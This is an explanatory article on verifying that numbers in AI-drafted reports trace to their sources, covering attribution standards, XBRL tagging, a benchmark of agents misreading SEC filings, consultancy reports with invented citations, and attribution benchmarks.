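# Checking that every number in an AI-drafted document traces to its source

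## What does it mean for a figure to trace to its source?

A figure in a document traces to its source when a reader can follow it to an exact place in a named report, table, log or database, find the same number there (or the numbers it was calculated from), and confirm that the number there measures what the document claims. "Figure" here means any number, together with its unit and what it measures, such as a revenue total, a growth rate or a drug dose. It does not mean a chart. The source is whatever material the document should be based on.

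People have long demanded that the figures in each other's reports trace to a source, and some audit offices have a colleague from outside the drafting team check each figure against the evidence before publication. AI assistants now write first drafts of reports, filings, research papers and summaries full of numbers. They run on large language models, programs that produce text a fragment at a time by predicting what comes next. An assistant that writes "$54.1 million" normally generates those digits the same way it generates the words around them. The digits usually match the source, but this process doesn't guarantee that they will.

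Suppose a company's annual report has a table, in millions of dollars, showing revenue of 48.2 for 2024 and 54.1 for 2025. An assistant reads the table and drafts the sentence "Revenue rose 12.2% to $54.1 million in 2025." Both figures trace to the table. The $54.1 million appears there directly, and the 12.2% is calculated from the revenue for the two years.

### Faithful to the source, or true?

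If the company's accountants made a mistake and real revenue in 2025 was $52 million, the drafted sentence is false but still faithful to the table. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as staying consistent with the source provided, and factuality as agreeing with world knowledge. A figure can also be factual but unfaithful. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, mentions an experiment in which researchers gave a language model a deliberately altered drug dosage and the model sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. The new value might be medically correct, but it doesn't match the dosage the model was given.

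Experimenters can use false texts to distinguish an answer that is true from one that comes from the source. *A Glitch in the Matrix* (2023) used texts that imply something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and tested where a model would say the tower stands. An answer of "Rome" shows that the model used the text, while "Paris" would be true but would show that it didn't. If the text had correctly placed the tower in Paris, nobody could tell whether the answer came from the text or from the model's memory.

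Tracing a figure to its source shows only whether the draft reports the source faithfully. If the source is wrong, the draft will be wrong too, even if every reference is correct. But limiting the check to faithfulness makes it practical, because anyone with a company's annual report can see whether the draft's revenue figure matches it. Finding out whether that figure is true would take an audit of the company.

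The field uses its terms loosely. Hallucination generally means fluent model output that is wrong, but Feng (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argues that output can be wrong only relative to a named reference, such as a source document or a knowledge base. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) makes a related distinction between factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. In *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024), grounding means that every claim in a response can be attributed to a document in a collection the user has chosen, such as the articles a healthcare company considers authoritative.

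Attribution is the relation between a statement and an identified source that supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides a workable test for it. A statement *s* is attributable to *P*, the identified parts of a source, if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". The test deliberately does not assess the quality of the source, which is left to other methods.

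A statement has to be complete before anyone can apply the test. Rashkin and colleagues use the answer "he was 25 years old", which can't be checked until the earlier conversation shows that it means "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". Likewise, a reader can check "It rose 12.2%" in a report only after working out what rose and over which years.

### Reported and computed figures

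The $54.1 million is a reported figure, meaning the assistant copied it from one place in the source. A reported figure may also be a rounded copy, and someone has to choose a rule for how much rounding is acceptable. In Solatorio's example, the official growth rate of the Philippines' gross domestic product in 2024 is 5.7%. A draft that gives 6% passes if the rule allows rounding to whole numbers and fails if it requires one decimal place.

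The 12.2% is a computed figure. It appears nowhere in the table, and it follows from two numbers that do:

(54.1 − 48.2) / 48.2 = 5.9 / 48.2 ≈ 0.122

Computed figures can be faithful to their source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) does not count as a hallucination anything a reader can infer from the document, and Rashkin and colleagues allow arithmetic over the source. They give the example of a source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for the three *Lord of the Rings* films, and a statement that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but accepting the statement also requires knowing that these three films make up the trilogy and assuming that all three times refer to the theatrical editions. With computed figures, the choice of inputs causes much more of the difficulty than the arithmetic does.

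A provenance record is the stored link from a figure to its place in the source, with the formula if the figure is a computed one. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, a test of AI agents that answer questions from company filings, keep five things for each number an agent reports:

- the exact span of source text, as a document and character positions;
- what the agent's answer claims the number refers to;
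- what the number printed at that span really refers to;
- the derivation, which is either a single copied input or a formula over several inputs, each with its own span;
- the first stage of the agent's work at which an error became visible.

The last item helps with debugging an agent, but a record for a finished draft doesn't need it. For the $54.1 million, the record would point to the revenue row and the 2025 column. For the 12.2%, it would point to two cells and include the division above. The record should also specify the version of the document, because sources change. Investment managers, for example, file restatements that replace rows in their earlier reports. Zhu and colleagues worked from a frozen snapshot of 2,163 documents for this reason.

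### What a number refers to

The third item in that list, what the printed number refers to, is easy to underrate. Digits in a table don't by themselves identify what they measure. A number's binding is the link between its digits and what they measure, and it has five parts. The failures below all occurred in the *NumTrace* tests, in which agents answered questions from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

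- The entity is the company, person, country or group that the number describes.
- The quantity is what someone measured: revenue, say, as opposed to profit. Zhu and colleagues call it the concept. Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model, gave ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within one year, 4,892, as its current debt, which was 4,955.
- The period is the date or span of time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took a Microsoft debt figure of 7,832 from a first-quarter report and gave it for the end of the fiscal year, when the right number was 9,227.
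- The unit includes the scale, such as thousands or millions. In a JPMorgan Chase pay table printed in plain dollars, Claude read $542 as thousands and reported $0.54 million.
- The scope is how much of the entity the number covers: one subsidiary or the whole group, one region or the world.

Errors of entity and scope often occur together. When asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but it is the holding of only one firm in the group. The group as a whole held 2,854,645 shares.

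Sometimes the binding isn't printed near the number. US investment managers list their holdings on a form that gives values in thousands of dollars if it was filed before 3 January 2023, and in single dollars if it was filed on or after that date. A reader who finds the right row but doesn't know this rule can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### How company filings already tag figures

Corporate reporting has had a partial answer to this for two decades in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), an international standard for recording what a number refers to in a form that software can read. XBRL calls each reported value, together with this information, a fact. XBRL International's *XBRL Essentials* gives the example of Acme Inc.'s $10 million profit in 2013, which has a value (10 million), a concept ("Profit"), a unit (dollars), a period (2013) and an entity (Acme Inc.). A shared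 dictionary, called a taxonomy, defines the concepts.

The SEC adopted rules in 2009 requiring companies to provide their financial statements in XBRL, according to its *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2025), and in 2018 it began moving to Inline XBRL. Inline tags sit invisibly around the numbers in an ordinary web page, so people and software read the same document. A reader can click on a tagged number to see its definition and reporting period, according to the SEC's *Inline XBRL* page. British filings follow the same model, identifying each tagged number by period, entity, unit and any further dimensions, according to the *Digital reporting glossary* from the UK's Financial Reporting Council.

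Following the pattern that XBRL International sets out for a revenue figure, the tag for the company's 2025 revenue would hold this:

| Part of the tag | Content |
|---|---|
| Text on the page | 54.1 |
| Concept | Revenue |
| Entity | the company's identifier code |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2025 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Scale | 6 (multiply by 10⁶) |
| Accuracy | −5 decimals (to the nearest $100,000) |
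| Value that software extracts | 54,100,000 |

Scale and accuracy are deliberately separate. Scale specifies how software should read the printed digits, and accuracy specifies how far to trust them. Accuracy matters for computed figures. If each revenue number is accurate only to the nearest $100,000, the underlying growth rate could be anywhere from about 12.0% to 12.5%, so a draft that reported 12.24% would be more precise than the table supports.

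XBRL has no fixed slot for scope, but taxonomies can add dimensions such as region or business unit. According to the SEC's *XBRL Glossary of Terms* (2024), a fact without such a qualifier applies to the whole domain. Zhu and colleagues took entity, concept, period and unit from the XBRL model and added scope.

Tags are sometimes missing or wrong. A growth rate that an assistant calculates may have no tag, and the SEC's tagging rules don't cover every table in a filing. Companies sometimes choose the wrong tag or one that is too broad. The same fact can also appear twice in one filing with different values, because of rounding or error, and XBRL International's *Inline XBRL Part 0* (2026) requires software to extract both. Still, where tags exist, a program can look up what a number refers to instead of guessing from row labels and column headings.

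### One sentence, five faults

The revenue sentence can contain errors that look alike on the page but need different checks. A value check tests whether the digits and arithmetic match the source. A binding check tests whether the draft correctly describes what the source number measures.

| Wording in the draft | Fault | Value check | Binding check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "revenue of $51.4 million in 2025" | miscopied figure | fails | passes |
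| "revenue of $48.2 million in 2025" | misattributed figure | passes | fails on period |
| "revenue of $54.1 billion in 2025" | wrong unit | passes | fails on unit |
| "revenue rose 10.9%" | wrong base | passes | fails on quantity |
| "ahead of the market's 9% growth" | invented figure | nothing to compare | nothing to compare |

The miscopied figure has two digits swapped. This is the simplest fault to detect with the source open, but it can be hard to see without it because later calculations may use the wrong figure. An assistant that misreads 54.1 as 51.4 and then computes growth from that number will write "revenue rose 6.6% to $51.4 million", where the two figures are consistent with each other but both wrong.

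The misattributed figure, 48.2, is a real number from the source used in the wrong place, so software that only searches the source for matching digits will approve it. The same search would reject the correct 12.2%, because the table doesn't contain that number.

Classifying a wrong unit as a binding error rather than a value error is a convention. Zhu and colleagues compare printed digits and ignore factors of a thousand, so "$54.1 billion" passes their value check despite the wrong unit. Solatorio converts a number to the source's unit before comparing, so under an exact-match rule the same error would count as a wrong value. Both approaches catch the error, but their error counts aren't directly comparable.

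The 10.9% comes from dividing the increase by the later year's revenue (5.9 / 54.1). The inputs and the division are correct, but the result is the increase as a share of 2025 revenue, while a growth rate is the increase divided by the earlier year's revenue. A checker who sees only "10.9%" has to work out how it was calculated, unless a provenance record gives the formula.

The invented 9% has no basis in the table. A market survey might show that it's true, but the draft was supposed to rest on the annual report. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* calls such additions extrinsic hallucinations, and calls misuses of material from the source intrinsic hallucinations. One of its extrinsic examples is the year "2016", which was missing from the source article but appeared in both a model's summary and the reference summary meant as the standard.

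### Why one error in a hundred is a lot

Suppose an assistant gets each figure right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. (The 0.99 is a round number for illustration; measured rates vary a good deal with the task.) A draft with *n* figures is then entirely correct with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 82% for 20 figures and 37% for 100. Nearly two in three 100-figure drafts would therefore contain at least one wrong figure. For 95% of 100-figure drafts to be entirely correct, the assistant could make only about one error per 1,950 figures.

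The assumption that errors are independent is shaky. An assistant that misreads a column heading gets the whole column wrong, and the 6.6% above was wrong only because the 51.4 was. If the 100 figures instead come from ten tables of ten, and the assistant has a 1% chance of misreading each table completely, the average is still one wrong figure per draft, but about 90% of drafts are clean and each bad one has at least ten errors. A spot check is more likely to catch a draft with clustered errors. A reviewer who checks ten figures at random in a 100-figure draft has a 10% chance of hitting a single isolated error, and about a 67% chance of hitting at least one of ten.

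## Which kinds of numerical error do AI drafts contain?

Some of the five faults in the revenue sentence are much more common than others. When Zhu and colleagues tested three AI agents on company filings in October 2026, the agents hardly ever miscopied a number. Their usual mistake was to copy a number correctly but misstate what it measured. Checking only the digits and arithmetic would miss all of those errors.

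Earlier tests couldn't have shown this clearly. Zhu and colleagues compared their test with twelve related ones. Several of those check what a number refers to, but none scores that separately from whether the digits are correct.

### How the test worked

Each agent was a language model working through four fixed steps. It wrote up to six search queries, each returning five passages from the 2,163 documents. It then quoted the lines it needed, chose a scale and a formula for each number, and wrote a short report with citations. Ordinary software ran the searches and evaluated the formulas, and the models had no web access. Because software did the calculations, the agents probably made fewer arithmetic errors than an assistant that does its own arithmetic while writing.

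The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and each answered all 540 questions once. Of these, 120 were about debt, earnings per share and fourth-quarter results in the ordinary financial statements of 30 large US companies. Another 200 were about deferred compensation, which is pay that executives have earned but will receive later. The remaining 220 were about the shares that investment managers report holding on Form 13F.

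Figures for pay plans and shareholdings are hard to interpret because their meaning often depends on a rule stated elsewhere. A company with several pay plans has to report each one separately, so an agent must match a balance to the right plan, officer and year. When an investment manager amends a 13F filing, the new rows sometimes replace the old ones and sometimes add to them.

Software then picked out the numbers in each agent's report, matched them to the filings where it could, and checked each one's value, binding and support separately. The value check allowed a difference of up to half a unit in the last stated digit, so "$54.1 million" would pass if the filing's figure was between $54.05 million and $54.15 million. A number passed the support check only if the cited passage backed both the number and its binding, and came from a primary filing that no later filing had superseded.

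### Right number, wrong account

A number can pass one check and fail others. GPT-6 Astra answered 256 shares for the Point72 group, but that was the holding of one member firm. Value passes because the agent copied the firm's figure exactly. Binding fails on entity and scope, and support fails because one firm's row can't back a group total. Comparing the answer with the group's correct total would have shown that it was wrong, but not what caused the error.

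Zhu and colleagues call this a "right number, wrong account" error. To measure how often it happens, let *N* be the number of scored claims. For each claim *i*, let *V*ᵢ be 1 if the value check passes and 0 if it fails, and let *B*ᵢ be the same for the binding check. The rate is then

(1/*N*) × Σ *V*ᵢ(1 − *B*ᵢ)

Each term in the sum equals 1 only when the value is right and the binding is wrong, so the rate is how far the pass rate falls when a checker tests bindings as well as values. For Claude, 99.0% of scored claims passed on value and 92.8% passed on both, which gives a rate of 6.2%.

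The software has to keep both verdicts for each number instead of merging them into one pass or fail, because the two separate pass rates aren't enough to work out the share of numbers that pass on value but fail on binding. Suppose 90 of a report's 100 numbers pass on value and 90 pass on binding. If the same ten numbers fail both checks, that share is zero, and a value check alone finds every bad number. But if ten numbers fail only on value and ten others fail only on binding, the share is 10%, and a value check misses half of the bad numbers.

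### What the agents got wrong

| Share of scored claims | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value passes | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Binding passes | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Support passes | 92.4% | 93.2% | 78.1% |
| Right number, wrong account | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| … on financial statements | 1.8% | 0.7% | 5.4% |
| … on deferred compensation | 1.0% | 0.3% | 6.2% |
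| … on shareholdings | 18.2% | 17.3% | 34.3% |

Across the three agents, 547 claims failed at least one check. In 394 of them, the value was correct but attached to the wrong account, while in 105 the digits or arithmetic didn't match. Errors of the first kind made up 82% of Claude's failing claims, 77% of GPT's and 68% of DeepSeek's. The balance seems similar in research papers written by AI agents, where about four in five unsupported numbers are misattributed.

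Mistakes about the quantity were the most common, making up 64% of the right-number, wrong-account errors. Period made up 13%, and entity and scope 12%. Many of the quantity mistakes are ones a tired analyst might make. For example, Claude and GPT both gave ExxonMobil's long-term debt due within one year as its current debt, which left out only $63 million of bank loans.

An agent can even give the right answer by luck. One answered a question about 2022 with a 50% limit from Apple's 2024 statement on executive pay. The limit was the same in both years, so comparing the agent's answer with the correct one would not have revealed the error. In all, 37 of the right-number, wrong-account claims matched the reference answer in this way. In a draft that someone updates every year, a citation to the wrong year's document could go unnoticed until the limit changes.

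AI drafts can also report a rise as a fall, or a fall as a rise. The value check misses this error because it ignores plus and minus signs. Of 350 claims that passed it and described a rise or a fall, 20 had the direction wrong. The binding check happened to reject all 20, but Zhu and colleagues warn that a reversed change can in principle pass both checks.

### Group holdings

The agents did worst when a question asked for the combined holding of a manager and its affiliated firms. Binding passed for 48.5% of Claude's scored claims on these questions, 41.9% of GPT's and 43.0% of DeepSeek's. When the question was about a single filer's position on the same form, it passed for 100%, 100% and 87.8%. So the agents could read the form, but they had trouble working out which rows belonged in the total, which depends on a column naming the other managers sharing each position.

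In half of the right-number, wrong-account errors on group questions (86 of 172), Claude gave one filer's own holding instead of the group's total. Some of these errors would be hard to notice. For example, Claude gave Jennison Associates' 23,240,649 Broadcom shares as the holding of the whole Prudential group, which was 28,526,203. That answer is about 81% of the correct total and looks plausible, whereas a reader might doubt that a large investment group held only 256 shares of a stock.

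These questions make up 11% of the test but produced 44% of all the right-number, wrong-account errors. Without them, the rate falls to 2.7% for Claude, 1.7% for GPT and 11.3% for DeepSeek.

The group results also rest on only nine groups of managers, so the uncertainty is large. When Zhu and colleagues resampled the groups to account for this, the plausible range for Claude's binding pass rate was 29% to 68%. The true pass rates may also be lower than the reported ones, because a financial analyst who reviewed a sample of the claims judged 11 of the 14 group answers that had passed on binding to be wrong.

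### How far to trust these rates

The rates don't estimate how often an ordinary AI draft contains errors, because Zhu and colleagues picked investment managers whose filings contained traps, such as amendments and affiliated firms, and most of the questions are on subjects that were chosen for their hidden rules. The financial-statement row is the better guide for a draft that mostly quotes revenue and earnings. In that row, Claude and GPT put fewer than one number in fifty on the wrong account.

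Search also limited the agents. In a separate trial with standard queries, six searches found all the necessary passages for 57% of the questions, but for only 10% of those about a manager's three largest holdings. An agent that never retrieved the right row was unlikely to report it, though it could have declined to answer. An assistant given the whole document might do better. The logs record the step at which each error first became visible, which may not be what caused it.

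The name of the measure is also slightly misleading, because it covers correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. DeepSeek had to name the three largest holdings of Jefferies Financial Group at the end of 2025 and say how the value of each had changed. It copied two values for Alphabet shares correctly, subtracted one from the other without error, and reported a rise of $243.5 million. But it had left out the largest holding, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The fund's value had risen by $70.7 million. Most people would call this a wrong answer rather than a mislabelled number.

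In 39 of Claude's errors, 37 of GPT's and 103 of DeepSeek's, the calculation is correct but the result does not match the reference answer. When these are excluded, right numbers on the wrong account still make up most of each agent's remaining failing claims (72% for Claude, 62% for GPT and 54% for DeepSeek).

The scoring software is a bigger worry. Its early version passed only 70.8% of Claude's claims on binding. Zhu and colleagues checked a sample of 224 failures and found that 172 were the software's mistakes, such as treating a refusal as a missing answer. After they fixed these, the same answers scored 93.8%. Anyone who buys or builds a tool for checking figures should expect similar mistakes, and should read a sample of its rejections before trusting its totals.

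The analyst checked 360 claims against the original filings. The results suggest that about 20% of the claims the finished software marks as binding failures are correct, and about 5% of those it passes are wrong. Because passes are much more common, the two kinds of error roughly offset each other. The analyst's judgments imply an overall binding pass rate of 88.0%, compared with 90.6% from the software. Claude ranks ahead of GPT in the analyst's judgments and slightly behind in the software's results, but the margins of error are too wide to tell which model is better.

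Of 31 sampled claims that the software had failed for miscopied digits, the analyst judged 26 to be correct. Actual copying errors may therefore be even rarer than the table suggests.

Claude and GPT also declined to answer more often than DeepSeek did (17.4% and 17.8% of the requested answers, compared with 3.3%). An agent that declines when it is unsure has fewer chances to be wrong, so part of DeepSeek's higher error rate may come from attempting questions that the others declined. The software also couldn't score 36.8% of the numbers Claude wrote, 4.3% of GPT's and 20.8% of DeepSeek's, mostly because the cited passage contained no number to compare them with. For these reasons, Zhu and colleagues don't rank the agents.

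### The Wellington staffing report

The published errors that look most like these are in a November 2025 document by the consultancy Deloitte, though AI may not have caused them. Deloitte calculated that the city council in Wellington, New Zealand, was overstaffed by 330 posts, judging by its ratio of full-time staff to every 1,000 households. Cutting those posts would shrink the workforce by 18.5% and save an average of NZ$33.9 million, according to RNZ (2025), the country's public broadcaster.

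*Mayor* (Wong, 2026), a local news report, describes errors behind the figure of 330 excess staff, several of them identified in a paper for a council meeting in late August 2026. Deloitte double-counted current employees with vacant roles and used three-year-old employment data from a campaign group, the Taxpayers' Union. It also counted every employee at a full-time salary, whatever hours they worked, and assumed that any role with "project" in its title was a duplicate. Deloitte's report overstated staffing costs by $21.5 million. The council's paper gave a more accurate figure of 284 excess staff, but did not correct for other assumptions that might also be wrong.

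Nearly all of these are binding errors, in which a number is attached to the wrong description. Filled jobs and vacancies differ in scope, a part-timer's pay is a different quantity from a full-time salary, and data from three years earlier cover a different period. Someone who checked only the digits and sums in Deloitte's workings might well have found no mistakes.

It is unclear whether AI contributed to the double counting. In a radio interview on 1 September 2026 the mayor, Andrew Little, said that "large chunks" of the report were "written by AI", but didn't say how much or which parts. Deloitte had said the week before that it uses AI-enabled tools "where appropriate", that a human has to sign off any findings, and that it was satisfied with the report's conclusions. Deloitte may have used AI somewhere in the work, but nothing in Wong's account connects AI to the double counting, which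 is an error consultants can also make without AI.

### Invented references and case studies

In most of the other consultancy reports that made news in 2025 and 2026, the problem was instead sources and examples that didn't exist. KPMG withdrew a report on AI in business after the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed its claims about their use of AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, had found the errors.

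Only five of the 45 references in KPMG's report on AI were accurate, but how many were fake depends on what counts as fake. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reports 40 fake titles. But 28 of the references had a paraphrased title or false details attached to a real source, according to EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*, and a reader could still have tracked down many of those sources.

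In Canada, a Deloitte report on the shortage of nurses and doctors, written for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers, according to Paoli (2025), *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. In August 2026 a watchdog said that it couldn't investigate, and internal emails showed that Deloitte had helped the government draft its response to a newspaper's questions, according to Brake (2026), *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*. In the most recent case, Cawley (2026), *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, reported up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies in one Accenture paper.

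GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines four reports from PwC's Middle East firm, dated 2024 to 2026, and one of them describes a product that apparently doesn't exist. It lists Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia as users of a PwC framework called Citizen Pulse. None of the cited pages mentions the framework, and GPTZero found little public evidence that it exists outside the report.

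Some of these reports did contain wrong figures. Another of the PwC reports gave China 13 million charging points for electric cars, citing the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's document gives a figure of 3.58 million, for public charging points. GPTZero noticed that 13 million appears elsewhere in the agency's data as a number of electric cars sold, and concluded that an AI tool had confused cars with chargers. That's a reasonable guess, but the match doesn't prove that the figure came from there.

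Two more PwC reports contain percentages that don't appear in the sources they cite: 73%, from a survey of chief executives, and 60%, about electric-car owners in the United States. Each figure could be invented, or real but attributed to the wrong source, and the cited pages alone aren't enough to tell which.

A clearer case is a report on loyalty schemes that EY Canada withdrew in May 2026. The report's summary put the worldwide market for loyalty points at more than US$200 billion, of which 30% to 50% went unused. Later pages misattributed the US$200 billion to the unused points alone. A reader could have caught this error without opening any source, because the two statements contradict each other. Ghani argues in *AI content review is crucial* that a routine check that the report's figures were consistent would have exposed it.

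### What is known about AI use in these cases

The table shows the public evidence of AI use in the cases other than Wellington. It also includes an Australian report by Deloitte for comparison, because the evidence of AI use is strongest there. According to ETSII UPM's *When AI «hallucinates»*, that report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, and Deloitte returned the final payment for the report.

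| Report | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | The republished version has a notice disclosing the use of Azure OpenAI, a commercial AI service |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | Press allegation; Deloitte acknowledged the errors and amended the report |
| KPMG | GPTZero's conclusion from the errors; KPMG was investigating in June 2026 |
| PwC Middle East | Scores from GPTZero's detector, and a link with a ChatGPT tracking tag |
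| EY Canada | An outside investigation attributed false references to AI |
| Accenture | Press accusation |

The tracking tag is better evidence than the scores, but it indicates only that someone obtained one link through ChatGPT, not who or what wrote the text around it. GPTZero's software gave an 84% chance that AI had written the whole Citizen Pulse report, but a detector's score can't establish how a document was written, as Brandsit's *False sources in PwC reports* points out. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in finding such cases. Its findings about the references are much firmer, since anyone can check whether a cited study exists. The Financial Times verified these findings for both KPMG and PwC, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed* and its later article *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors*. PwC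 said that it would update a "limited number" of citations.

These cases don't give an error rate, which would require knowing how many reports consultancies drafted with AI, how many figures those reports contained, and how many of the figures somebody had checked. The public cases are also a skewed sample. GPTZero found the PwC reports through an automated search for false citations, which could easily have missed a report with genuine references and misattributed figures. Anyone with a search engine can expose an invented study, but showing that Deloitte had counted the same jobs twice took information about the council's staff, which outsiders seldom have. Misattributed figures could therefore be much more common in consultancy reports than the news coverage suggests.

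## What do attribution benchmarks measure, and what do they miss about numbers?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI models. Attribution benchmarks score how well a source supports what a model writes. A high score is a weaker reason than it seems to trust the figures in that model's drafts. Most of these benchmarks give one verdict to a whole sentence or answer, and the scoring software can miss a number with the wrong year or unit attached.

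### How people apply the attribution standard

The test from Rashkin and colleagues, "According to *P*, *s*", depends on what an ordinary hearer would accept. In their study, the hearers were nine trained annotators. An annotator first read the model's output without the source and decided whether its meaning was clear. "Bradman scored 299" fails here because a reader can't tell what he scored in. If the output passed, the annotator saw the source and decided whether it supported all the information in the output. Hiding the source at first matters because a reader who can see it tends to fill in whatever the output left out. Five annotators judged each output, and the majority verdict counted.

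One of the tasks was to describe part of a table in a sentence, which is close to what an assistant does with an annual report. The instructions cover misattributed figures. A table of first-week album sales gives 436,000 for *Watch the Throne* and 204,000 for *Lasers*, and annotators have to reject a caption that swaps the two. They also have to reject a caption that calls a row of election results "seats" when nothing in the table labels those numbers. One model in the study credited the baseball player Manny Trillo with 1,780 hits and 1,562 stolen bases. Both numbers are in the table, but 1,780 is his games played and 1,562 is his hits.

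The standard therefore covers what a number refers to as well as its digits, and people can apply it fairly consistently. Pairs of annotators agreed on 92% of their attribution verdicts for table captions, and on 88% or 89% for the other tasks. The annotators were somewhat lenient, because when two of the paper's authors rechecked 100 examples from the other tasks, they rejected some that the annotators had accepted. One was a claim about John Mayer that relied on a sentence giving only his surname. A similar gap in the source for a figure would leave doubt about which person or thing the figure describes.

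The main problem with human annotation is its cost. Even experienced annotators needed more than three minutes for each table caption, so five verdicts on one caption took about sixteen minutes of paid work. Most later benchmarks instead use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two papers from 2023 turned the standard into scores for text with citations. Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the statement they follow. A model that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

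Gao, Yen and colleagues automated both scores in a benchmark called ALCE (*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, 2023). ALCE treats each sentence as one statement. Let *C* be the set of passages that sentence *s* cites, and let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if the judge model classifies text *P* as fully supporting *s*, and 0 otherwise.

- The sentence has a recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise its recall is 0.
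- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In other words, it can't support the sentence alone, and the other citations can do so without it.
- A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. Otherwise its precision is 0.

The software then averages recall over all sentences and precision over all citations.

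Suppose an assistant writes three sentences about the company from earlier and cites three passages. Passage A is the income table, which shows revenue of $48.2 million for 2024 and $54.1 million for 2025, and an operating profit of $6.1 million for 2025. Passage B gives the number of staff as 280 at the end of 2024 and 310 at the end of 2025. Passage C describes the head office.

| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision |
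|---|---|---|---|
| "Revenue rose 12.2% in 2025, and staff numbers rose from 280 to 310." | A, B | 1 | A: 1, B: 1 |
| "Operating profit was $6.1 million in 2025." | A, C | 1 | A: 1, C: 0 |
| "Revenue for 2025 was $48.2 million, and the company ended the year with 310 staff." | A, B | 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Recall is 2/3 (67%) and precision is 3/6 (50%). Five of the six figures are right. If the third sentence also gave the staff as 280, only four would be right, but neither score would change, because that sentence already fails.

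The scores also depend on the judge model detecting that 48.2 is the figure for 2024. If it accepts the third sentence because the number appears in passage A, recall rises to 100% and precision to 83%, and the only fault still recorded is the harmless citation of the head office page. The judge could also make the opposite mistake by rejecting the first sentence because 12.2% doesn't appear in the table. ALCE gives little information about that risk, since its questions don't cover mathematical reasoning.

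Gao and colleagues found that the judge model's verdicts matched people's 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. ChatGPT's recall was 73.6% on factual questions answered from Wikipedia and 51.1% on questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one the judge model scored highest on recall. On the answers that people also checked, this raised recall by 8.6 points when the judge model scored them but only 4.6 points when people did. Some of the apparent improvement came from picking answers that the judge model overrated.

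In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used 34 human annotators to audit Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the engines' sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Responses that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because engines often copied from the pages they cited, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

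The audit used responses from February and March 2023, so its percentages can't be used to judge current products. But its method of judging one sentence at a time is still common. Liu and colleagues pointed out that a sentence can contain several claims that need separate checks, and left finer scoring to future work.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding to test whether a model's long answers stay within a document it is given. Each task includes a request and a full document of up to 32,000 tokens (fragments of text), according to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025). The tasks include answering questions, summarizing and rewriting, in fields such as finance, medicine and law.

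The current version of the benchmark, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), dates from December 2025 and averages the scores of two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each judge passes or fails a response as a whole, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail it. The judges also fail responses that avoid the request. Without that rule, a model could score well by writing sentences that the document supports but that are uninformative, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue".

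Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in that paper, 74.2%, followed by GPT-5 at 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro at 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 62.1%. Newer models weren't reliably better, and GPT-5.1 scored only 50.0%. In March 2026 a newsletter by Doroshenko put GPT-5.2 in the lead with 76.17%. GPT-5.2 is older than GPT-6 Astra, which Zhu and colleagues tested in October, so the best score may well have risen since.

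These percentages measure the share of responses in which every claim is supported, not the share of individual claims that are supported. If every response contained five claims, each with the same independent chance of being supported, a score of 74.2% would mean that about 94.2% of claims were supported. With twenty claims per response, it would mean about 98.5%, so the same score can reflect very different error rates. It can't be converted into an error rate for figures, because the judges don't count figures. The task writers also had instructions to avoid mathematical reasoning, so the benchmark probably tests few growth rates or totals.

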